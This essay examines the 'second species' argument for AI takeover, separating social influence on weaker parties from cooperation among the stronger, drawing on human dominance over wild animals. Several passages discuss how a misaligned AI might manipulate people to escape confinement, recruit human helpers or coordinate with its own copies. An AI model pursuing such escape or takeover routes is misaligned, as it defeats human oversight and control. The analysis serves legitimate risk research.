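# Winning over the weaker or cooperating among the strong: two social routes to power in human–animal relations and AI takeover arguments

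## Human power over animals and the argument from it about AI

Humans hold more power over other animals than any other species does, and some of the best-known arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) start from that fact. If superior abilities gave humans control over the fate of gorillas and chimpanzees, then machines with greater abilities than humans could come to control the fate of humans. Writers on AI call this the second species argument. Several of them count social abilities, such as communication and cooperation, among those that made humans powerful. How far the comparison applies to machines depends partly on what those social abilities did for humans in their dealings with animals.

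### What human dominance consists of

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), write that when humans and other animals come into conflict over land, the humans tend to get it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.) The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), similarly defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Wild animals, meaning those whose breeding humans do not control, are the clearest test of such power. Cattle and dogs are a separate case because humans have shaped them over many generations.

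Weight is one rough measure of human power over animals. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's people at about 430 million tonnes and its wild land mammals, excluding bats, at about 20 million, a ratio of more than twenty to one. When sea mammals and domesticated animals are included, humans make up 36% of all mammal weight, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025).

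Much of this gap is recent. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that wild mammals had a total weight of about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the total for people and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total for wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

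The figures for wild mammals are the least certain. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate that 158 species alone weigh 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) reject this estimate as unreasonably high in *Reply to Santini et al*. The dispute matters little here, because people would outweigh wild mammals almost four times over even at double Santini's figure.

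The number of species humans take from the wild is a more direct measure of control than weight, because a population can shrink without anyone controlling it. In *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023) examined conservation records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that people hunt, fish or collect 14,663 of them, or 31%, for food, pets, medicine and other purposes. Over the same geographic ranges, humans exploited about 5 to 300 times as many vertebrate species as each of 19 other predators did. The records list human use as a threat to 39% of the species that people use.

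Human power is nonetheless uneven. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an estimate that wild land animals, including insects and other invertebrates, together weigh about ten times as much as people. The kind of dominance that matters for AI is mostly over large animals, which are least able to avoid people.

### The second species argument

In the version that AI Impacts gives, the argument has three steps:

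1. Humans dominate other animals primarily because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if a new "species" surpasses humans in those abilities, control of the future will pass out of human hands, and most of what would have made that future worth having will be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this line of thought widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that humans owe their position to their cleverer brains, which produced both technology and "complex social organization". If machine brains came to surpass human brains as human brains surpass those of other animals, machines could become as powerful relative to people as people are relative to animals. The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book compares this to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. In a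 2015 talk, Bostrom also argued that people could not simply switch off a superintelligent machine. Chimpanzees had good reason to switch humanity off, he said, but failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, which such a machine would do better.

Russell calls the same worry the gorilla problem. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019), reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell observes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. Russell's conclusion is more modest than the one AI Impacts lists. Russell argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, that humans will build machines with superhuman intelligence, and that humans therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves.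 Russell treats this as a problem to solve and proposes a solution, in which machines remain uncertain about what people want and defer to them.

The name "second species" comes from Richard Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks humans can. Ngo is more exact than Bostrom about how intelligence lets humans control the world, which is by enabling them to coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. Ngo expects AI systems to eventually outdo people at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control", and defends four claims: people will build AI much more intelligent than humans; these systems will act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals; the goals will conflict with human ones; and the systems will gain control of humanity's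 future. Ngo sees a significant chance that all four will come true without a concerted effort at prevention.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, puts the least weight on animals. Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight" and uses it as background to a separate argument that an agent that plans well will usually have an incentive to gain power, whatever its objectives. The report then sets out six premises, including that people will have strong reasons to build such agents, that agents with safe objectives will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year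 later raised it to above 10%. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith still offered the species comparison as the shortest case for worry, suitable when there is time for only two sentences, but again denied that it was sound logic.

One of Carlsmith's reservations applies to every version of the argument. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will decide a great deal about how they build and empower AI. The animal case can therefore show at most what happens once a more capable party with its own aims exists, not whether people will create one.

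This is why Ngo, Russell and Carlsmith all spend much of their effort on goals. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behaviour from ordinary failure with an example from finance. A trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a stock has made a mistake while pursuing the right objective. Misaligned behaviour is closer to that of a competent employee who steals from the company. An AI need not become conscious or form desires to be misaligned. Russell expects the trouble to come from objectives that people themselves write down and get slightly wrong.

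An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI, whether one system or many, gains control of the world's future against people's will, by force or otherwise.

### Does intelligence bring dominance?

The comparison with animals can support a conclusion about AI only if humans owe their position to cognitive ability. If intelligence generally brought dominance, more intelligent species should also dominate less intelligent ones among other animals, but they do not seem to. AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any clear sense. Carlsmith makes the same observation about chimpanzees and mice.

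These pairs are weaker evidence than they look, since elephants and moths have little to fight over. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a better example. Chimpanzees share territory with leopards and lions, which are less intelligent but kill chimpanzees fairly often. The post's author, who claims no expertise in zoology, knew of no pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls the local ecosystem or wipes out the less intelligent animals that threaten it.

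The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related objection in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had brought no such gain. A supercomputer might therefore be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with far more brainpower but no corresponding control.

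Davis's objection is the harder one to answer because it concerns the same quantity that Bostrom relied on. It rules out a smooth relation in which power grows in proportion to intelligence. But intelligence could still matter enormously past a certain point and hardly at all before it, as the LessWrong post itself concludes. On this view, a qualitative divide separates humans from all other animals. Species on the human side win against species on the other side, and differences among the other animals, such as that between a chimpanzee and a leopard, matter little.

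Commenters on the post mostly place this threshold at the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, though one argues for weapons. One commenter quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies with large effects began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. This date is too late, because humans, unlike chimpanzees, had spread across most of the planet long before farming. Our World in Data also reports that the weight of land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to about 90 million 10,000 years ago, a decline it links to human migration. But Chapman is right that most of the growth in human power came later. In the 1850s, wild mammals still weighed as much as people and their domesticated mammals together, and human brains can hardly have changed much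 since then.

Cognition can still explain human dominance if dominance requires a qualitative cognitive divide. But then an AI that is merely more intelligent than people may not dominate them, just as chimpanzees do not dominate leopards despite being more intelligent. The argument about AI therefore needs a second divide, above the human level, and the post leaves open whether one exists. It might, since a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, as Carlsmith notes, while a computer's clock runs about ten million times faster. People can also copy software far more easily than they can train another expert. But these are differences of speed and number, and nobody has shown that they would produce a divide like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

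Ngo's version assumes only that AI will surpass people at the particular tasks through which people keep control, not that more intelligent beings always rule less intelligent ones. Two parties on the same side of a threshold can still compete, and the one better at the relevant tasks has the advantage. The difficulty for Ngo is specifying which tasks those are.

The term "cognitive abilities" is too broad to settle that. AI Impacts notes that a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over people. Russell similarly argues that there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence", because machines can be very good at one ability and lack another. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. If the term covers every mental ability in which humans surpass other animals, the claim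 that cognition made humans dominant is almost certainly true, but very little follows from it about a machine that is better than people at some of those abilities and worse at others.

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities in which humans outdo other species: planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering, explaining, imagining, experimenting and cooperating. Bostrom, in the chapter that *Superintelligence 8* summarises, picks out six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. He counts one of these as a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

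Carlsmith's and Bostrom's lists both include social abilities, but different ones. Carlsmith includes cooperation, and Darimont and colleagues credit cooperative hunting, along with cognition, for the technology that made humans such unusual predators. Bostrom includes social manipulation, which an AI would practise on the people it meant to escape or control. Transpolitica's explanation of how people manage animals stronger than themselves includes both: humans group together, and they use cunning to outwit the animal. A hunter who lures a tiger into a trap is manipulating the tiger, whereas hunters who agree on who will dig the pit and who will keep watch are cooperating with one another, and the tiger need not respond to anything they communicate. If part of the human advantage over other animals was social, the question is whether humans used it on the animals or with one another.

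## Two meanings of gaining power by social means

Influence on the weaker party means getting it to do what the stronger party wants by working on its beliefs, desires, fears or social instincts. Cooperation within the stronger group means that its members act together, divide labour and share knowledge, whoever or whatever they dominate. A prison governor who promises early release for good behaviour is influencing the prisoners. Guards who divide up the night shifts and tell each other which doors stick are cooperating, and they would benefit whatever the prisoners believed or wanted.

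"Stronger" and "weaker" describe positions in a relationship, so one person can be both. A guard is stronger than a prisoner but weaker than the prison governor. The sociologist Richard Emerson wrote in the *American Sociological Review* that it is "vacant" to say that someone has power without saying over whom.

### A test for telling them apart

Two questions distinguish influence from cooperation in most cases. Whose conduct has to change because somebody addressed them? Would the method still work if the target were an inert obstacle? Addressing someone here includes giving any signal they perceive and respond to, such as a gesture, an offer or a loud noise. An inert obstacle can be heavy or even moving, like floodwater, but it perceives nothing.

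Suppose protesters are sitting on a road. The police can clear it by cooperating with one another or by influencing the protesters. To carry the protesters off, officers have to agree on where to stand and when to lift, as a road crew would to move a boulder. This would work just as well if the protesters were unconscious. An officer can instead order them to leave, which works only if they hear the order, understand it and decide to go.

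The test applies to methods, and a single event often involves several. In that case, it helps to ask which ones the stronger side could have done without. If the officers were able and willing to carry off everyone who ignored the order, the order saved them effort, but their control of the road did not depend on it.

### Influence and plain force

Influence takes several forms, which differ in what they require of the target.

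| Method | What it works on | What the target must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Beliefs or choices, through communication | Understand the message |
| Deception | Beliefs or automatic responses | Perceive a misleading sign |
| Intimidation | Fear | Recognise a danger and avoid it |
| Bargaining | Desires, through terms both sides accept | Understand an offer and keep to it |
| Payment | Desires, through a reward | Want the reward and connect it with the act |
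| Plain force | The body | Nothing |

Persuasion and deception overlap, since a liar does both. But people can also persuade with honest arguments, and a hunter can deceive an animal with a decoy even though they share no language.

Intimidation is easy to confuse with force because people who make threats can usually use force too. In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) mentions the "unquestioning obedience" that a robber with a knife or gun can count on. A robber who shows a knife and waits for the victim to hand over a purse depends on the victim's fear, while one who knocks the victim out and takes the purse doesn't need the victim to feel or do anything.

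The sociologist Michael Mann ran into this ambiguity when defining military power. In the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), he defined it as physical force organised as "concentrated coercion". In a later preface he changed the last words to "concentrated lethal violence", because an employer who threatens to dismiss workers also coerces them, without any military power. The narrower definition still covers both threats and killing, since Mann sums up the message of military power as "If you resist, you die". The threat influences those who obey it, and plain force is used only to kill those who refuse.

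The same preface describes how most states escalate against unrest. Police begin with riot tactics that injure people but rarely kill them. Mixed units of police and soldiers may then fire into the air and brandish clubs and tear gas. If that fails, the army starts killing. The shots into the air hit nobody and work only by intimidation, so they would have no effect on a boulder.

Unlike the other forms of influence, bargaining and payment require the stronger party to give something up. A party that can easily take what it wants has little reason to pay for it, so payment is some evidence that it needs help it cannot get by force. But members of the stronger group also bargain with one another. Arendt recalls that during the French student revolt of 1968, President Charles de Gaulle went to see his generals and won their support through concessions, because commands would not have been enough.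 In relation to the students, this was cooperation within the stronger group. A bargain can therefore belong to either category, depending on who the parties are.

### Hard cases

A landowner pays a guard to keep villagers off an estate. The landowner is influencing the guard, but the guard is on the stronger side, so in relation to the villagers the wage buys cooperation within the stronger group. The guard's own actions toward the villagers are separate from this, and may involve force, such as dragging them to the gate, or fear, such as standing there with a rifle to keep them away. If the landowner hires a villager as the guard, the hiring itself is influence on the weaker party.

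A scarecrow counts as influence, even though it has no language and the farmer who put it up may be miles away, because it works only on a bird that takes it for a person. Netting over the same crop blocks birds just as it would block hail, which a scarecrow can't stop. It may sound odd to say that the farmer has "addressed" the crows, which is why the test needs its question about inert obstacles.

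Divide and rule can work by influencing the weaker parties, even though its purpose is to stop them from joining forces. A governor who tells each of two peoples that the other is planning an attack is influencing both, and the scheme fails if they do not believe it. The governor's own officials may cooperate no better than before. A governor who instead keeps the two peoples apart by destroying the only bridge between them is using force.

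Defectors move from one category to the other. An invader who offers a local official a post is influencing a member of the weaker party. Once the official starts collecting taxes for the invader and naming people who resist, the two are cooperating within the stronger group. Arendt observes that occupiers immediately try to set up a "Quisling" government (after Vidkun Quisling, who led one in Norway under German occupation) as a local base of power. The official may remain weaker than the invader while becoming stronger than the neighbours, so Emerson's question of "over whom" needs a separate answer for each relationship.

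Some cooperation is possible only after the stronger party has gained influence over the weaker one. An invader who cannot persuade, frighten or pay anyone on the other side will have no defectors to cooperate with, but can still rely on cooperation among its own troops.

### How the distinction fits theories of power

The closest pair of terms in sociology comes from Talcott Parsons. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *collective and distributive power*, a 1960 essay by Parsons distinguished the distributive aspect of power, "power by A over B", from the collective aspect, the power of A and B together. The distributive aspect is prominent when the amount of power is fixed, so that one party can gain only if another loses, and the collective aspect when people cooperate to increase their joint power over a third party. Mann uses the same two terms in the third volume of *The Sources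 of Social Power* and adds that most real relationships involve both. Workers and employers, for example, may be in conflict, but they also have to cooperate to earn a living.

Mann's collective power resembles cooperation within the stronger group. His main twentieth-century example is the extraction of resources from nature, which grew enough for the world's population to rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. Soil and coal are inert, so nobody had to influence them. But the term also covers cooperation between employers and workers, where one party is stronger than the other.

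Distributive power does not correspond well to influence, because it includes power over others however one gets it. Farmers who fence off a valley and shoot the wolves inside hold distributive power over the wolves, whether or not they changed any wolf's behaviour. Parsons's terms describe who holds power and at whose expense, whereas influence and cooperation are ways of getting it. People can cooperate with one another to gain distributive power over someone else.

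Mann also defines power in general as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. This definition suits relations among people better than relations with wild animals, since a farmer who shoots a wolf does not get it to do anything. Russell's definition, which concerns achieving one's own objectives, covers this case.

Arendt uses "power" for what arises when people "act in concert" and "violence" for action that relies on implements. She argues that power always needs numbers, while violence is possible without them up to a point. Her most extreme case is slavery. Slaves outnumbered their master, but in her view his rule rested more on the "organized solidarity of the masters" than on superior means of coercion. This is almost exactly cooperation within the stronger group. But Arendt gives no historical evidence for this claim, and masters also controlled slaves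 through threats and rewards, which are forms of influence.

Arendt's "power" is nonetheless broader than cooperation among those who dominate, because it includes the support a government receives from the people it governs. This support comes from both soldiers and officials and ordinary subjects, and Arendt does not treat the two sources as different in kind. She allows one possible exception to her rule that violence depends on power. Robot soldiers might let a single person destroy anyone at the push of a button, without having to win over the victims or keep an army loyal.

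Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management in the early twentieth century, contrasted power-over with power-with. Power-over is the power of one person or group over another. In a passage that Esther Derby quotes on her blog, Follett describes power-with as "a jointly developed power, a co-active, not coercive power". An article from IESE Business School quotes her remark that the problem is how people can together get control of a situation, not how to get control of people. This resembles the question about inert obstacles, since a situation cannot be persuaded. Follett, however, wanted managers to develop power-with alongside their workers, so her idea includes cooperation between the stronger and the weaker. She also saw power-with as a better goal than power-over, but hunters can have both at once, because the power they develop with one another gives them power over the herd.

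### Keeping the weak from organising

How much a group gains from cooperating depends partly on how well its opponents cooperate. Mann calls the resulting imbalance "organizational outflanking". *Outflankers Or Outflanked?*, a study of the idea in organisations, traces the term to his 1986 volume. On this account, the many obey the few because they lack an organisation of their own that would let them do otherwise. They need not believe that their rulers deserve to rule. Each may want change and still obey, knowing that anyone who resists alone will lose.

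The sociologist G. William Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* draws on Mann to explain why open class conflict has been rarer than inequality. Conflict requires both owners and workers to organise over a large area, and classes without property have usually found this very difficult. So although well-organised ruling classes existed for much of Western history, class conflict was important only in certain periods, such as ancient Greece, early Rome and modern capitalism.

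Domhoff also describes the opposite situation, in which the many can act together and the ambitious individual has no allies. Before the first civilisations, ordinary members of a group may have kept would-be rulers in check through gossip, scorn, shunning and, if necessary, assassination. *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power* (2012) therefore places collective power first in human history and distributive power much later. That order holds only for power among people, since the same early groups were already killing animals for food.

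Outflanking does not always involve influence. If the weak have never organised, the strong may not need to do anything to keep them apart, and their advantage comes from their own cooperation. Influence is involved when the strong work to keep the weak apart. Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power*, quotes Floyd Hunter's study of an American city given the pseudonym "Regional City", where policy-makers handled people with little power through warnings, intimidation, threats and, in extreme cases, violence. Sometimes they cut a person off from all sources of support. Isolating someone usually means influencing other people, since friends and employers have to be persuaded or frightened into staying away. Arendt similarly claims that rule by terror depends almost entirely on the disappearance of organised opposition.

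Preventing cooperation among the weak is thus another form of influence, and it can be easier than the others. A ruler can keep people from uniting by spreading enough suspicion that they do nothing, whereas making them work requires getting each of them to act. This difference matters more for power over people than over wild animals, which have never had a species-wide organisation for humans to break up.

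### "Social manipulation" and "large-scale coordination"

Writers on AI use social terms for both routes. "Social manipulation", from Bostrom's list of abilities, refers to influence. *Superintelligence 8* lists its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging courses of action that the AI wants, all of which require the AI to change what people do.

An AI that talks its way out of confinement is influencing people who, at that moment, control it. They are "the weaker party" only in the sense that they end up dominated if the takeover succeeds. Similarly, a lone hunter may be physically weaker than the animal.

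Ngo uses the phrase "large-scale coordination" for what people in a complex society do with one another, without gorillas taking part. The phrase doesn't specify who an AI would coordinate with, which could be copies of itself, other AI systems or people it has recruited. Human recruits are like the invader's defectors, because the AI has to influence them before it can cooperate with them.

The claim that humans dominate through social skill and that AI will have more of it is therefore incomplete. If human dominance came from cooperation among humans, that is a reason to worry about AI systems that work well together. It would not show that an AI could gain control by persuading people, which would need separate evidence.

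### Whether one ability could serve both

One might object that the distinction matters little because both routes depend on the same ability. The obvious candidate is working out what others believe, want and intend. A swindler uses it to guess what a victim will believe, and a hunter uses it to guess where a partner is about to run.

A reader's comment on *Superintelligence 8* lists three explanations from the research literature for how humans became able to reshape the earth. Terrence Deacon emphasises the use of symbols, Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker emphasise recursion (the ability to nest one phrase or thought inside another), and Michael Tomasello emphasises the ability to share goals and intentions, which lets people divide up a task and work on the parts simultaneously. Symbols and recursion make language possible, but people can use language to lie as easily as to plan. Shared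 intentions favour cooperation more clearly, because a person cannot share a plan with someone they are deceiving about it.

So a common ability is plausible, and an AI that was very good at reading minds would probably have an advantage at both influence and cooperation. But mind-reading is not enough for either. Influence also needs a target that can respond and some way of reaching it, while cooperation needs partners with compatible enough goals and usually some reason to trust them. Nor is mind-reading strictly necessary. Ants coordinate the work of huge colonies largely through chemical signals, and an anglerfish can lure its prey without any idea of what the prey believes.

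The two routes can also fail separately. People could reduce an AI's influence by limiting whom it communicates with, but it could still cooperate with other AI systems over their own links. Cutting those links would hinder the cooperation without making the AI less persuasive.

For the same reason, success by one route is weak evidence about the other, even if both draw on the same ability. Hunters who killed mammoths together may have relied heavily on working out what the others were thinking, but we could not infer from this how much they could have achieved by trying to change a mammoth's mind.

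## Whether humans persuaded or deceived wild animals

Humans used some of their social skills on wild animals as well as on one another. They almost never bargained with wild animals, but they routinely deceived them, and in a few places people and wild animals still exchange signals. These methods differ from force in how much they depend on the animal's response. A call works only if the animal reacts to it, whereas a spear works without any reaction.

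### Weapons, traps and concealment

Hunting with a spear, pit or snare is not influence, however much thought goes into it, because none of these depends on what the animal believes or wants. A spear thrown at a deer would hit a log just as well. A pit catches anything heavy that moves onto its cover, and a snare on a trail tightens around any animal of roughly the right size.

Adding bait changes that. A hunter who hangs meat over the pit uses the animal's hunger, and an angler who hides a hook in a worm deceives the fish about what it is biting. Even covering an unbaited pit with branches is minimally deceptive, because it makes the pit look like solid ground. But this deception is not social, since a deer could just as easily fall into a natural hole under dead leaves.

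Concealment differs from deception because it leaves the animal with no belief about the hunter. On the North American plains, it depended mostly on the wind. The archaeologist Jack Brink explains in *Imagining Head-Smashed-In*, a book about bison hunting, that bison detect danger more by smell than by sight. In 1820 the explorer Edwin James saw bison as far as eight or ten miles away break into a run as the wind carried his party's scent across the Platte River. Hunters therefore approached from downwind, which required knowledge of bison but sent them no signal.

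The painter Paul Kane's account of one hunting technique fits either disguise or concealment. Kane, who travelled near Edmonton in the mid-1800s, described as many as twenty hunters crawling toward a bison herd in single file, each with his head at the heels of the man in front. The bison took almost no notice. Local hunters told him that the animals mistook the line for a big snake, which would make it a disguise. It was concealment if the bison ignored anything low and slow.

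### Lures, decoys and disguises

The simplest lures exploit curiosity. James reported that hunters of the pronghorn, a fast North American grazer resembling an antelope, lay down out of sight and waved a handkerchief or cap on the end of a ramrod. The animal hesitated for a long time between curiosity and fear, then came close enough to shoot. The hunter influences the pronghorn by showing it the cloth, but the cloth does not imitate anything, and the pronghorn need not believe anything false about it. Bison are less curious, though the archaeologist George Frison told Brink that he could attract them too. At dawn, with the wind right, he moved slowly into view, stood still and moved again, and the herd would get up and walk slowly toward him.

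Decoys exploit an animal's social instinct to join its own kind. Ducks tend to land where other ducks are already sitting, so a decoy on the water attracts them. In 1924, archaeologists digging in Lovelock Cave, Nevada, found eleven duck decoys about 2,000 years old. They were made of reeds, and some were covered with feathers. The hunter does little himself, however, and can sit in the reeds and wait once the decoy is on the water.

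Some hunters deceived bison by disguising themselves as animals. Bison in a herd tolerated wolves nearby because a wolf was little danger to an animal that stayed with the others. The artist George Catlin described hunters who crawled half a mile or more under a wolf skin until they were close enough to pick out the fattest animal and shoot it. Kane and a companion, François, acted out a wolf attacking a calf, one wearing a wolf skin and the other a bison skin. When the "wolf" jumped on the "calf", the calf bellowed, and the herd charged to its defence so fast that it nearly ran the two men over. They shot two bison. Brink has no doubt that the trick came from Indigenous hunters. The "buffalo runners" of the plains used similar imitations to lead whole herds as part of much larger communal hunts.

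The anthropologist Rane Willerslev describes an elk hunt in *Soul Hunters* (2007), his book about the Yukaghir, a hunting people of northeastern Siberia. (North Americans call this elk a moose.) An old hunter puts on a coat of elk hide with the hair facing outward and a hat with elk ears, and covers his skis with skin from an elk's legs so that they sound like an elk walking in snow. He rocks from side to side as he moves. A female elk with a calf hesitates, then walks toward him, and he shoots them both.

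### Is imitation a social skill?

One answer is that imitation only tricks the animal's senses, as an anglerfish's lure does, and so differs from lying to a person. On this view, the hunter only has to know that a certain shape or sound brings the animal closer. A loudspeaker could play a calf's bellow as well as François could produce one.

But some imitators had to understand or respond to the animals' behavior, which picking a lock does not require. The Yukaghir hunter has to notice when the elk is wavering and adjust his movements, much as a swindler adjusts a story to a victim's expression. Kane and François relied on knowing how bison treat one another, specifically what a herd does when a wolf attacks a calf. Brink describes plains hunters who attracted a herd by whirling around, dropping to the ground and lying still. Stillness alone would have drawn no attention and constant running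 would have scared the herd, so the hunters had to time their movements to suit the animals.

It seems fairest to judge each case by whether the trick would work unattended. A duck decoy would, so it is little evidence of its user's social skill, while the elk hunter's dance is stronger evidence because the hunter has to perform it.

Imitation counts as influence in either case, because influence depends on the target's response, not the hunter's talent. A false distress call is arguably even a dishonest kind of persuasion, since the cow understands the message. But the hunter can send only messages that the animals already send one another, so he can signal that a calf is in trouble but can't ask the herd to come back in the autumn. The effect also doesn't last. When Kane and François jumped up, the surviving bison fled.

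### Tracking and mind-reading

Tracking raises a similar difficulty, although trackers usually try to keep the animal from noticing them. Louis Liebenberg, in *The Art of Tracking* (1990), argued that when the trail disappears, skilled trackers in the Kalahari work out what the animal was probably doing and where it would go next, partly by imagining themselves in its place. This looks like the mind-reading that people use on one another, and there seems little reason to call it a different ability when it is used on an antelope.

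The case against counting a tracker's predictions as social is that people also predict things that have no minds. A sailor uses the wind and current to predict where a drifting boat will end up, and nobody calls that social. Some of what looks like mind-reading may be the same kind of knowledge, such as the rule that thirsty animals go to water. More importantly, the tracker does not communicate with the animal, and he does not affect its behavior until he attacks.

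The objection shows that tracking animals is not influencing them. But humans may still have used a social ability in tracking and gained power from it without influencing the animals. Even if social intelligence helped people dominate animals in this way, it would not follow that people could make animals do what they wanted.

### Fear of the human voice

People can also drive animals away without meaning to. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, put automatic cameras and speakers at waterholes in Greater Kruger National Park. Animals about ten metres away heard a recording of men and women speaking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots, or birds as a harmless comparison, all at the same volume. Across 4,238 trials with 19 species, animals were twice as likely to run from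 the human voices as from the lions, and they left the water 40% faster. Eighteen of the species either ran more often or left sooner when they heard people.

Elephants were the exception, since they ran more when they heard lions than when they heard people. But this running was often defensive or aggressive. Some bunched together and advanced as a group, and some attacked the speaker. They never did either when they heard people, and instead left the waterhole sooner.

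Similar experiments elsewhere produced the same pattern. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* (2024) reports that, in the median comparison with leopards, cougars, bears, dogs or wolves, animals were 2.1 times more likely to flee, or to flee faster, when they heard humans. In *Wolves respond differently to human cues as they expand into urban landscapes* (2026), 58 individually recognised wolves showed fear in 81% of records after hearing human voices and 39% after hearing birds.

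This is almost the opposite of persuasion, because the animals fled from calm conversation, which carries no threat. They probably fear humans because humans kill them. Zanette and colleagues link the fear to global surveys showing that humans kill prey at much higher rates than other predators do, and some hunting, mostly illegal, still takes place in the Kruger area. Humans used force first, and animals then learned or evolved to avoid them.

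Whether the fear adds to human power depends on what people want. It helps farmers by keeping animals out of their fields, which saves some fencing and shooting. It works against hunters, which is one reason they need disguises, and against tourists who have paid to see a rhinoceros. A tourist who scares an animal away has not influenced it in the sense used here, because the tourist wanted it to stay. People do influence animals when they use the fear on purpose, as with a scarecrow. Zanette and colleagues cite experiments in which recorded voices kept wildlife out of areas on the scale of square kilometres for as long as 16 weeks, and suggest using the method to protect animals from poachers. The wolves, however, grew less afraid the more often they heard the recordings, so the method may stop working if no real danger follows.

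### Calling honeyguides

Some wild animals come when people call. The greater honeyguide, a small African bird, eats beeswax and knows where the bees' nests are, but bees can sting it to death. People can subdue the bees with smoke and cut the nest open. The bird chatters to get a person's attention, then flies from tree to tree toward a nest.

Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether honeyguides respond to the call of Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique, a loud trill followed by a grunt. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Claire Spottiswoode and two Yao hunters made 72 searches of 15 minutes each, while a speaker played the hunters' call, Yao words or dove sounds every seven seconds. With the hunters' call, the chance that a honeyguide would guide the party rose from about 33% to 66%,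 and the chance of finding a nest that way rose from 17% to 54%.

The birds might have liked the sound for its own sake. To find out, Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, repeated the experiment at two sites with two calls. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, whistle a melody to attract honeyguides. The researchers played Hadza whistles, Yao calls and a control sound (a honey hunter calling out his own name) on 75 walks in Tanzania and 77 in Mozambique. The share of walks on which a bird offered to guide was as follows:

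| Site | Hadza whistle | Yao trill and grunt | Man calling his name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (Hadza area) | 81.5% | 24% | 26.1% |
| Mozambique (Yao area) | 25.9% | 73.1% | 50% |

The birds at each site preferred the local call, so neither call is attractive in itself. Both calls faded over distance at about the same rate in the two places, so the local call didn't simply carry better. The individual percentages are rough because each sound was tested on only about 25 walks per site, but the reversal between sites is hard to explain unless honeyguides learn the call that people around them use.

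This is honest persuasion of a wild animal. People use the call to signal that they are ready to follow, and the bird changes its behavior in response. But people did not persuade the birds to start guiding. Young honeyguides try to lead people within weeks of leaving the nest, even in regions where hardly anyone follows. The call lets the bird choose a partner for something it was already inclined to do.

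The Hadza whistle may also work as a disguise. Hadza men carry bows while looking for honey, and told the researchers that they whistle partly to "sound like birds". If game animals don't recognise the whistle as human, the same whistle that recruits a bird also deceives them. Spottiswoode and Wood suggest this for future research, since their experiment did not test the whistle on mammals.

The birds' reward varies. Yao hunters leave wax out for them, sometimes on a bed of leaves. *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* (Wood, Pontzer and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Hadza instead hide, bury or burn honeycomb to keep the birds hungry and willing to guide again, though the birds could usually still pick up scraps. Honeyguides raised the rate at which the Hadza found bee nests by 560%, and the paper estimates that 8 to 10% of the Hadza diet came from nests found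 with the birds' help.

Neither practice amounts to bargaining. The wax left for honeyguides is at most a reward for guiding, although Yao hunters believe that a bird left without it will guide less well in future or lead people to dangerous animals. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (2025) confirms that honeyguides sometimes lead people to animals other than bees, but concludes that the birds are probably not punishing anyone.

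### Fishing with dolphins

At Laguna, in southern Brazil, people and wild bottlenose dolphins have caught migrating mullet together for more than a century. The fishers stand in line at the edge of a canal while dolphins drive the mullet toward them. The water is too murky to see the fish, so the fishers throw their nets when a dolphin gives a cue, usually a sudden deep dive.

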